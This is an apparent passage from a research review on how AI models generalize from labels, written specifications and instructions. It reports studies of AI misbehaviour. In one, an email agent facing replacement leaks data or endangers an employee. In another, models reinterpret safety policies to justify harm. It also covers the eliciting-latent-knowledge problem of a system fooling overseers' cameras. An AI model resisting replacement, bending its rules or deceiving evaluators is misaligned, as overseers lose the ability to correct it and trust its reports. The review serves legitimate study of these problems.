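Prediction works better once researchers have measured how a behavior spreads in other models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe answers about that subject and others, such as home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy. They then fitted

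Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of answers showing the behavior on the training subject, q is the share on the other subject, and Φ⁻¹ is a function that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fit all five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model and predicted its results from the others, the line typically explained 94 percent of the variation for sycophancy but only 67 percent for unsafe advice.

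The slope β also depended on which layers training adjusted, even when the examples stayed the same. When training adjusted only three of the model's last layers, the unsafe behavior spread less to other subjects than when it adjusted three of the first. For medicine and home repairs, the slopes were 0.37 and 0.63. The rule a network learns from the same labels can therefore depend on which parts of the network training can change.

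Larger models do not reliably avoid unintended rules either. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines accidental patterns in the data used to train Tülu 3, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. From the same examples, these models learned to leave out an introduction such as "Sure, here is the code" when a request contained "Write a Python function", and to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model learned such patterns most consistently, but all three learned them to a significant degree.

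### Human preferences and particular intentions

Pretraining can make a model's preferences resemble those of people. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a task in which people learn an invented word, such as "wudsy", from labeled objects. The word might mean "blue", for example, or "blue or small, but not both". Across four experiments, language models matched people's learning at least as well as the best earlier models, which, unlike the language models, had logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not" built in.

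This is evidence that a model and a person may generalize similarly from the same examples. But the people in such experiments also have to guess what the experimenter means by "wudsy", and a model that perfectly reproduced their guesses would reproduce the wrong ones too.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an intention that no general preference could reveal. Its method has a language model label examples without any human labels, by searching for labels that the model can predict from one another and that follow simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a problem can't both be correct. The method did as well as training on the correct labels for judging whether answers were true and whether mathematical solutions were correct.

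Wen and colleagues then designed a task that they expected to be impossible. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun and created pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". They asked Llama 70B only which poem was better, and counted the one with "sun" as correct. The method did no better than random guessing. It failed because the model had no information that this person cared about the sun, not because the feature was difficult to detect. A one-line program can check whether a poem contains the word.

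The method's successes also depended on the model favoring the feature the researchers wanted. Asking which answers are true evidently led the model to that feature, but asking which poem is better did not. Someone who prefers poems about the sun could fix this by labeling some pairs or mentioning the sun in the instructions, but either would give the model information that the original task left out.

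The same applies to the August study's ranking. If two developers collect the same passages of Spanish code and English prose, one to detect Spanish and the other to detect code, a model that reliably learns to classify by language will work for the first developer but not the second.

A developer who wants to detect code can still benefit from knowing that models usually learn language instead when both features fit the labels. Before training, the developer can add correctly labeled examples of Spanish prose and English code, or name code as the intended feature. The ranking of features can show when such help is likely to be necessary, but the developer still has to specify which feature is intended.

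## Whether a written specification supplies what labels leave out

Developers can identify the intended feature in a task specification, a written statement of what the labels are supposed to mean. For the red squares labeled A and the blue circles labeled B, the sentence "A means square" is enough. The earlier proof about two groups with identical datasets applies only to learners that receive nothing but the data. If each group adds a specification, the learner receives different inputs and can produce a different rule for each group.

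A few words can also identify the intended concept. If a reader already has a thousand concepts that might define a task, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one, because 2^10 is 1,024. Naming the concept does the same in a word or two, and the reader can then apply it to inputs that nobody has collected.

### Instructions compared with examples

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested both ways of identifying a task. Each sentence they used had two features. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location. People and models saw one sentence labeled X and one labeled Y, where either feature could explain the labels, and then had to label a third sentence.

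When the instructions didn't name the feature, people were right about half the time, except when the feature was negation, which they always picked. When the instructions named the feature, people got perfect scores on five of the six tasks. The two best versions of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, came close, but the other models did poorly.

In a second experiment, people and models labeled up to 20 sentences and learned the correct answer after each one. If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has an even chance of ruling out the wrong feature, so the chance that both still fit after ten sentences is 1 in 512. One of the GPT-3 versions did better than people, although every model fell well short of an ideal learner. These models are long out of date, but the comparison still shows that examples identify the task only if the two features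 sometimes predict different labels, whereas an instruction can identify it even if they never do.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Companies that moderate online content usually have a written policy. Many train a classifier on posts that people have labeled under this policy, but as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the policy from the labeled posts.

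The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download, instead take a policy and content as input, reason about how the policy applies, and output a decision. A gaming forum, for example, could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it later without retraining the model. OpenAI first developed this approach for its internal tool Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. Training therefore still used labels, but to teach the model how to apply policies in general.

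OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for three tests. In the first, the model received several policies at once and had to classify a text correctly under all of them. The other two used public datasets and the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

| Model | Correct under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
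|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

OpenAI made the safeguard models from the gpt-oss models in the last two rows. In the first test, the gpt-oss models received the same policies but did much worse, so a model needs skill in applying a policy as well as the text itself.

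OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It gives no figures, so it is hard to know why. The labels may reflect sensible expert decisions that the policy doesn't state. The classifiers could also benefit from shortcuts if the test content comes from the same source as their training data. In either case, the finding is evidence that a written policy doesn't contain everything useful in the labels.

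*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared a written policy with examples, using posts from the social network Bluesky. Models received either a policy of about 3,000 words or a set of examples made up of ten earlier moderation decisions for each type of violation and ten safe posts. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples. Human annotators had judged only 2.7 percent of these posts unsafe, so the difference amounts to about one post.

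For most of the open models, the policy worked better than examples. When given examples, models did best with ones typical of each violation and much worse with the past violations most similar to the post under review, which led them to flag too many posts. Examples also took longer to process because many contained images. Gemma 4, an open model, handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and about 10 with examples.

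### Whether a model follows the policy it receives

If a classifier's training data always come with the same policy, the classifier can get every label right while ignoring the policy's text. This training set is also ambiguous, because following the policy and memorizing its usual verdicts give the same answers. To separate the two, developers have to change the policy and keep the content the same.

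*CoPE* (2025) describes a training method based on this idea. Its developers wrote contradictory policies, so the same post might violate one and be acceptable under another. A model can then label each post correctly only by using the policy text that comes with it.

Models without such training often fall back on their usual verdicts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image-screening programs and found that they often recognized risky content but did not reliably follow a changed policy. *LPG* (2026) reports that models that reason freely before deciding tend to skim the policy and rely on their earlier safety training.

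Majumdar and colleagues found something similar with Llama Guard, a model Meta fine-tuned to detect a fixed list of harms. On the random Bluesky posts, its F1 score was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it was based on, scored 0.44 with the same policy. The fine-tuning apparently made the model less responsive to written instructions.

### Changing the prompt during training

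Text can also affect what a model learns from examples. Two papers from October 2025 describe a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on examples with an added instruction asking for the behavior they do *not* want it to learn. They remove the instruction when they use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they used "You always capitalize your responses" instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals. The training answers were the same in all three cases.

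One proposed explanation is that training changes a model most when the examples are surprising. If the training answers are in Spanish and in capitals, but the prompt asks only for Spanish, then training would change the model's general habits less through the Spanish than through the capitals. The effect also depends on what the prompt says. In another experiment, which used code with security flaws, a prompt that mentioned the flaws reduced the harmful side effects of training, but a similarly worded prompt that left them out did not.

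Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on a correlation like those in the earlier sections. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training set, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had scores of 3 or 4, and all others had scores of 0 to 2. In the test set, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores. Ordinary training made the model rely on the correlation and do badly on the test. Adding an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance prevented most of this loss. Instructions that named something else, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

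In the August 2026 study of feature strength, naming the intended feature also changed what fine-tuned models learned. Inoculation prompting instead requires developers to know which unintended feature to name, and the wording can matter a great deal. To stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues tried the training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct." It worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave", although most readers would think the two mean the same thing.

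### Documents that explain the examples

Developers can also train a model on descriptions of the intended behavior before training it on examples. AI companies write long documents, called model specifications or constitutions, about how their models should behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on many artificial documents that discuss its specification.

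Li and colleagues illustrated the method with preferences about cheese. In the fine-tuning conversations, an assistant expressed preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favor affordable things, because they favor American things, or for no reason beyond taste in cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one specification that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations.

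The first model came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the documents. The conversations contributed too, because models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

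Li and colleagues then tested the method on harmful behavior. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model should accept its own replacement. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without emails or tools.

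With both the documents and the examples, the rate of harmful behavior fell from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. The strongest alternative skipped the documents and fine-tuned on examples that included written reasoning based on the specification, which left rates of 48 and 14 percent, respectively.

The advantage was largest when there were few examples, in a range that Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, the alternative did nearly as well at the high end of that range, where both methods brought the rate close to zero. A large number of examples with written reasoning may convey much of what the documents do, or the test may have become too easy to reveal a difference.

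Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to apply the method to Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents about the desired traits improved results on most but not all of the safety tests, and the team spent many weeks getting the method to work. Early versions of the model could list the traits when asked about good principles for an AI but did not reliably show them in conversation, so a model can state what a specification contains without reliably acting on it.

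The team also had trouble with the examples. To teach the model to use its own initiative appropriately, they wrote conversations in which it asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each conversation was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

### The rule-following problem

The main objection to relying on a written specification is that it is finite too, and someone has to interpret it. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the general problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined a teacher who trains a pupil to follow the instruction "add 2" and checks the results for numbers below 1,000. Past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher objects, but the pupil thinks he is continuing in the same way. He has understood the instruction as we would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to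 2,000, 6 up to 3,000, and so on".

The earlier numbers fit both ways of understanding the instruction, so pointing to them does not correct the pupil. The teacher could explain the rule in other words, but the pupil might understand those in an unexpected way too. If people always needed an interpretation to follow a rule, they would need a second interpretation to apply the first, and so on without end.

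Saul Kripke developed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defined a function called "quus" by

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

A person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", a function that fits all their past answers but gives 5 here, and asks what fact about them rules this out. They might say that they learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the skeptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. They might point out that they are disposed to answer 125. Kripke replied that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what someone would answer does not determine what they ought to answer.

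Kripke noted the resemblance to Goodman's riddle, but the skeptic goes further. Goodman never doubted that "green" and "grue" mean different things, while the skeptic concludes that no fact determines which of two such meanings a person has in mind. In Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein accepts this and explains talk of meaning by the practice of a community, which counts people as meaning addition if their answers generally agree with everyone else's. Many philosophers reject this reading. They point out that Wittgenstein described a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that people show in what they do.

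If the skeptic is right, the problem extends beyond written specifications. There would also be no fact about what annotators meant by "positive" or which feature a developer intended, and so nothing for a specification to get wrong. But a weaker version of the objection remains even if people do mean definite things. Suppose the developers of the film-review task write, "Label a review positive if it contains praise." One reader might take "praise" to mean complimentary words and another, sincere approval, so they would still disagree about the sarcastic review. The developers could add a sentence about sarcasm, but they can't add one for every case on which two readers might differ.

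### Relying on concepts the reader already has

The usual reply is that text works because the writer and the reader share concepts and habits. A cook who reads "simmer until tender" doesn't consider that "tender" might mean something different on Thursdays. Most adults would continue the "add 2" series in the same way, so a teacher can convey the whole infinite series to them by saying "add 2." This reply doesn't refute Kripke's skeptic, but it explains how a short text can settle far more cases than it mentions. It also implies that the text will fail when the reader lacks those concepts.

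Some evidence for this comes from language models. Tan and colleagues trained a small model to answer in capitals when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They found that inoculation prompts that relied on an invented association like this worked only after the model had learned it.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on policies that use unfamiliar concepts. It paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first had ordinary rules that could each be applied separately. The second added exceptions and conditions. The third had the same structure as the second but used fictional concepts defined in the policy. A model had to identify exactly which rules a conversation violated.

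| Model and method | Ordinary rules | Exceptions and conditions added | Fictional concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

We would expect the drop in the last column if models depend on familiar concepts, since the policies contained the definitions they needed. But the scores exaggerate the drop, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The policies averaged about 29 rules in the second version and 33 in the third. If mistakes on different rules were independent, the fall from 42.3 to 8.0 percent would correspond to a fall from about 97 to 93 percent in accuracy on individual rules. Some of that fall could also be because the third version was longer. Models can therefore learn new concepts from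 definitions to a considerable extent, but they make more mistakes with them than with concepts they already know.

### When readers of the same specification disagree

Even familiar words can leave room for disagreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as fairness and business success. In more than 70,000 cases, twelve models from four companies differed substantially in which value they favored.

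They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against the company's published Model Spec, using three other models as judges. When the five models gave similar answers, the judges found fault with all five by majority vote in 0.7 percent of cases. This rose to 9.7 percent when the five disagreed most, even though a wider range of answers should be more likely to include an acceptable one.

In some of these cases, the specification's principles conflicted. It required models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid giving dangerous information. When a request might come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, any answer could violate one of the two principles. This is the reverse of underdetermination, because conflicting principles may leave no rule that fits.

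In other cases, the judges read the same principle differently. A parent asked for a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. The judge o3 rated the answer acceptable because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the requirement to be factual because it left out two well-established theories. That requirement can be read as "say nothing false" or as "leave out nothing important", and many answers would satisfy both readings.

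Across 5,000 answers, pairs of judges agreed between 68 and 77 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 overall. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations, not from oversights.

These figures don't show how often specifications fail in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult. They also acknowledge that the values came from conversations with Claude models, and that pretraining differences and other factors could explain some of the disagreement. Even so, in a random sample of the generated requests, all five OpenAI models passed 76 percent of the time.

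Specifications often clarify their principles with worked examples, but readers have to decide how far each example extends. OpenAI's Model Spec included an example in which a model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues regard this as inconsistent with the tobacco example. One could reply that the essay would have to mislead readers about medicine, whereas a business plan need not make false claims. The example alone does not establish whether that difference matters.

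People also disagree in this way. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 classified a crude insult aimed at Christ as intolerance because it targeted a religion, while Qwen3.5 classified it as merely rude. Two of the researchers examined cases where these models disagreed and judged which had made the better decision. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27, compared with 0.81 when the researchers had labeled the whole collection of posts. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that people with the same policy can agree about most posts and still disagree about the difficult ones.

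### Adding reasons or adding rules

Explaining the purpose of each rule in a specification, or adding more detailed rules, may prevent misreadings. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third broke them into many subrules. The second and third were equally long, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

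Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harmful actions. Li and colleagues call this policy misuse and measured how often it occurred.

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Both additions helped, but reasons helped more, possibly because a reason rules out a whole class of readings at once. Someone who knows only the rule "do not share confidential data" might argue that an unmarked file isn't confidential. Someone who also knows that the rule exists to protect customers can see that the missing mark makes no difference. A subrule about unmarked files would settle this case but not the next unforeseen one. The reasons may also have made models more willing to follow the rules, and the experiment does not separate this effect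 from better understanding.

Written reasons help only if the author had a reason that bears on the case. If OpenAI requires factual answers so that users don't come to believe false things, that reason doesn't settle whether a parent may have a science curriculum without evolution, because the parent knows what is missing but the children may not. If someone at the company had considered whose beliefs the rule was meant to protect, another sentence could record the answer. If nobody had, there was no earlier intention to write down, and the company would have to make a new decision.

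## Whether annotators' intentions or expected deployment should decide

When a written specification leaves a case open, developers can ask what the annotators were trying to record, or they can look at where people will use the system and keep the features that still predict the right answer there. These two approaches can conflict. Suppose a company buys the labeled film reviews to find out which films audiences liked, but the annotators meant to label the wording. "Positive" is then the right label for the sarcastic review given the annotators' intention, but the wrong one for the company's purpose.

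### Whose intention counts

Several people usually shape a label. The designer of the film-review task might want the reviewer's opinion, the person who writes the guidelines might tell annotators to look for "praise", and an annotator might take that to mean complimentary words. The interview questions in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguish errors, which depart from the written guidelines, from mismatches, which are any labels the researcher would not want, so a label can follow the guidelines exactly and still be a mismatch.

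In commercial projects, the designer may not know which instructions the annotators followed. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reports that annotators often don't know what a dataset is for, so they label the same kind of case differently. One expert said that labeling teams frequently revise a client's guidelines to work more efficiently. Another said that some clients explain details in meetings, and people easily forget them.

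Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whose intention should decide depends on why the designers asked other people for labels. The paper is about training language models on people's judgments of their answers, but its distinctions apply to labels in general. Annotators may be an extension of designers who lack the time to judge every case, in which case the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Annotators may instead supply evidence, for example about whether a medical claim is true or what their community finds offensive. It would be irrational for designers to ignore that evidence just because they had expected something else. Finally, annotators may have the authority to decide how a system should behave. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group of annotators, and probably also the designers' consent to be bound by their decisions.

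The right check depends on the annotators' role. Comparing their labels with the designers' own answers makes sense if the annotators stand in for the designers. Low agreement among annotators is a bad sign if they are reporting a fact, but is expected if they represent a public that disagrees.

Guidelines can largely determine whether annotators apply their own views or someone else's. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labeling, which invites annotators to give their own opinions, from prescriptive labeling, which asks them all to apply one view. They had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

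| Question and guidelines | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators who were asked to apply criteria but given only a short definition disagreed about as much as those asked for their personal feelings, and about similar posts, so they were probably relying on their own views. Labels collected this way are neither a survey of opinions nor a consistent application of a policy, and Röttger and colleagues say that much existing data is of this kind.

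High agreement shows that annotators applied the guidelines in the same way, not that the guidelines matched what the designer wanted. If the guidelines for film reviews defined praise as complimentary words, careful annotators could all mark a sarcastic review as positive.

Detailed instructions can also cause the priming discussed earlier. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) traces biases in language benchmarks to the instructions that dataset creators wrote for online workers. Many workers may deliberately imitate a sample question that the designer wrote in the instructions, even though neither the workers nor the designer meant its phrasing to define the task.

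### The diamond and the camera

Even when everyone agrees on what the labels are supposed to mean, a model can learn to predict the labelers' beliefs instead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's defenses, and people watch the room through a camera. The sequences of actions that the system considers are too complicated for people to follow, so a predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each sequence, and the system chooses one whose forecast looks good to them.

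A forecast can look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast the video correctly in the second case, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

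People train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, which can include attempts to tamper with the camera that are clumsy enough for anyone to notice. At least two reporters fit all these labels. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of the room into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault or a robber's bag. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

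| Situation | In the training set? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on the pedestal | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | yes | no | no |
| A thief takes it after obvious tampering | yes | no | no |
| A thief takes it after tampering that no person could detect | no | no | yes |

In the grid of colored shapes, one labeled blue square ruled out the color rule. Here the last row is the example that would distinguish the two reporters, but the labelers would get it wrong. They can add correct labels only where they can tell what happened, and in those situations the reporters agree. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and fits the labels better than the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues consider adding more cameras and sensors, which would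 help people label more cases, but they expect that a sufficiently sophisticated system might find plans that fool those too.

Anyone who appeals to the annotators' intentions needs to specify whether the annotators' goal or their answers should count. Their goal was to record whether the diamond was there, which favors the direct translator, but the answers they would actually give favor the human simulator. Kripke similarly argued that how people are disposed to answer addition problems doesn't determine how they ought to answer them.

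Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into mathematics. They represent the world as a set of variables that affect one another, some of which the developers cannot observe. An answer y to a question about variable Y is honest if

P(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the system observes) for every other answer y′,

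where P is the system's own probability. An honest answer can be false if the system is mistaken, although Friedl and colleagues show that a capable enough system with enough information will be right whenever it is honest.

Their main theorems cover two cases. In one, the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty and always misses one kind of bug, which is in 10 of them. A system that detects every bug and answers honestly will match 990 labels, while one that predicts the engineer's verdicts will match all 1,000. By the theorem, every system that earns the best possible score under this feedback will simulate the evaluator. The theorem does not apply to systems that score slightly lower, so a system that matches 990 labels could still be honest.

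In the other case, the engineer makes no mistakes on the training data but would make some elsewhere. Both systems then score perfectly in training. If the training method doesn't favor either one, it may produce the one that simulates the engineer.

This second theorem applies the earlier argument about identical datasets to honesty. It rules out a guarantee but does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. It also does not rule out methods that are not indifferent, such as a learner for which the direct translator is simpler, or a method that examines the network's internal calculations as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. That assumption leaves out the translation from coordinates to "inside a robber's bag", which Christiano and colleagues regard as a crucial part of the problem.

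### Judging a feature by where it keeps working

A developer could try to avoid these questions about intention and meaning by looking only at prediction. On this view, a feature is legitimate if it will go on predicting the right answer where people use the system, and a shortcut is a feature that will stop doing so. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a definition of this kind. They split the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, and require that

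- in training, s gives information about the label y that c does not;
- in deployment, s gives no information about y beyond what c gives.

Some models predict which of two search programs will do better at finding the lowest point of a mathematical landscape. Some search programs use only information about which of two points is lower. Stretching the heights unevenly without changing their order doesn't affect these programs, so a model that predicts their performance should give the same answers before and after.

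Tanaka and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. One model's R² was 0.85 on the original landscapes but only 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model that received only the ranks of the heights had an R² of 0.66 on both. Tanaka and colleagues recommend that models use only information the search programs use. But by their own definition, whether the exact heights are spurious depends on the landscapes the model will be used on. If those all resemble the original ones, the exact heights remain useful and the first model is the better choice.

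The same feature can therefore be legitimate in one deployment and not in another. In the skin-lesion example, surgical ink would be a reliable cue if a hospital used the program to sort old photographs of lesions that doctors had already marked. But the ink would not help a doctor who was using the program to decide which lesions to mark.

Knowing the deployment matters because models with similar scores on an ordinary test can perform very differently on other inputs. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, to recognize objects in photographs. The copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. On the ordinary test, their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.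 The ordinary scores gave little indication of which copies would do better on the pixelated images.

They found similar differences in ten models that detected eye disease in photographs of retinas. The models differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Another experiment tested 100 language models on working out whom a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent on the ordinary test, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

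When equally accurate models behave differently, a developer who knows what the deployment requires can choose a better one without losing accuracy on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from that of the surgical ink, which a model may be unable to ignore without losing accuracy on that test.

### Training rules to disagree

A developer can choose between models this way only if at least one of them has learned the right feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method called DivDis that is designed to produce different rules. It uses the labeled training set and unlabeled examples from the setting where people will use the system. If the training set contains pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, the unlabeled examples might include cows in the desert.

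The method has two stages:

1. Train one network with several "heads", which share most of the network but give separate answers. Every head must fit the training labels. On the unlabeled examples, training pushes the heads' answers toward being statistically independent of one another.
2. Find the unlabeled examples on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

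Lee and colleagues measure dependence with mutual information, the number of bits of information that one head's answer gives about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone is not enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer on the unlabeled examples would disagree completely while using the same feature. The earlier example of colored shapes illustrates what the measure favors. If the unlabeled collection has equal numbers of all four kinds, the four rules that fit the training set compare as follows.

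| Pair of rules | Share of objects on which they agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Color; shape | 50% | 0 bits |
| "Red and square"; "red or square" | 50% | 0.12 bits |
| Color; "red or square" | 75% | 0.31 bits |

With two heads, the measure ranks the pair in which one head sorts by color and the other by shape above pairs that include a grue-like rule. This ranking comes from the method and the unlabeled data, not from the training labels.

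Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training photograph had a matching background. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis scored 82.4 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for training two networks independently and using a few extra labels to choose between them. Extra labels can't pick out a network that recognizes the bird if both networks have learned the background. In a separate comparison, DivDis did better with four extra labels than two other methods did with 128.

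DivDis was less successful on photographs of celebrities, where the features only partly overlapped. It scored 55.0 percent on the hardest group, compared with 81.1 percent for an earlier method whose settings the researchers had tuned using information about the groups. DivDis also needs unlabeled examples in which the features predict different labels. If the first cow in the desert appears a year after the system goes into use, DivDis will have lacked the examples it needed to separate the two rules.

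Expected deployment and human judgment have different roles. The unlabeled collection shows which disagreements matter, and the person who labels a cow in the desert decides which rule is right. This fails if the person can't recognize the right answer. In the vault example, DivDis might produce both the direct translator and the human simulator. People asked to label videos of undetectable tampering would then say the diamond was there and so select the human simulator, although the disagreement might at least warn them to investigate.

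### Asking the user

Asking people works better when they know the answer but haven't expressed it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee by moving its arm. The person keeps the cup upright every time but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They might not care about the laptop, or they might have been concentrating on the cup, and the demonstrations fit both explanations.

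The robot's software measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares that variation with simulations in which a robot either pursues the feature or ignores it, since people usually keep a feature more consistent when they are paying attention to it. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then reports which feature is still uncertain and requests more demonstrations from the user.

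In a study with 12 people, researchers compared three ways of asking for more demonstrations. Naming the open feature improved the robot's learned behavior by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst test movements. Asking without guidance worsened it by 0.018, and first showing people what the robot had learned worsened it by 0.016. The improvement from naming the feature was small. The message also always named the right feature, so the study did not test how well the software finds such features by itself.

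The method can also miss some gaps. If the laptop had been in a far corner during every demonstration, its distance from the cup might have varied little, and the software could have inferred that the user was controlling that distance. The language model could also remove a feature that matters only to this user, just as the fondness for poems about the sun could not be inferred from general preferences.

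In a later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had users choose between two simulated movements instead of demonstrating again. The software keeps what it learned about the features the user handled consistently, discards what it inferred about the open features, and picks pairs of movements that differ mainly in those. In simulations, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by 13.0 percent on average after five questions, and by 30.8 percent in the best case. In another study with 12 people, both the new method and a message naming the open feature improved what the robot learned.

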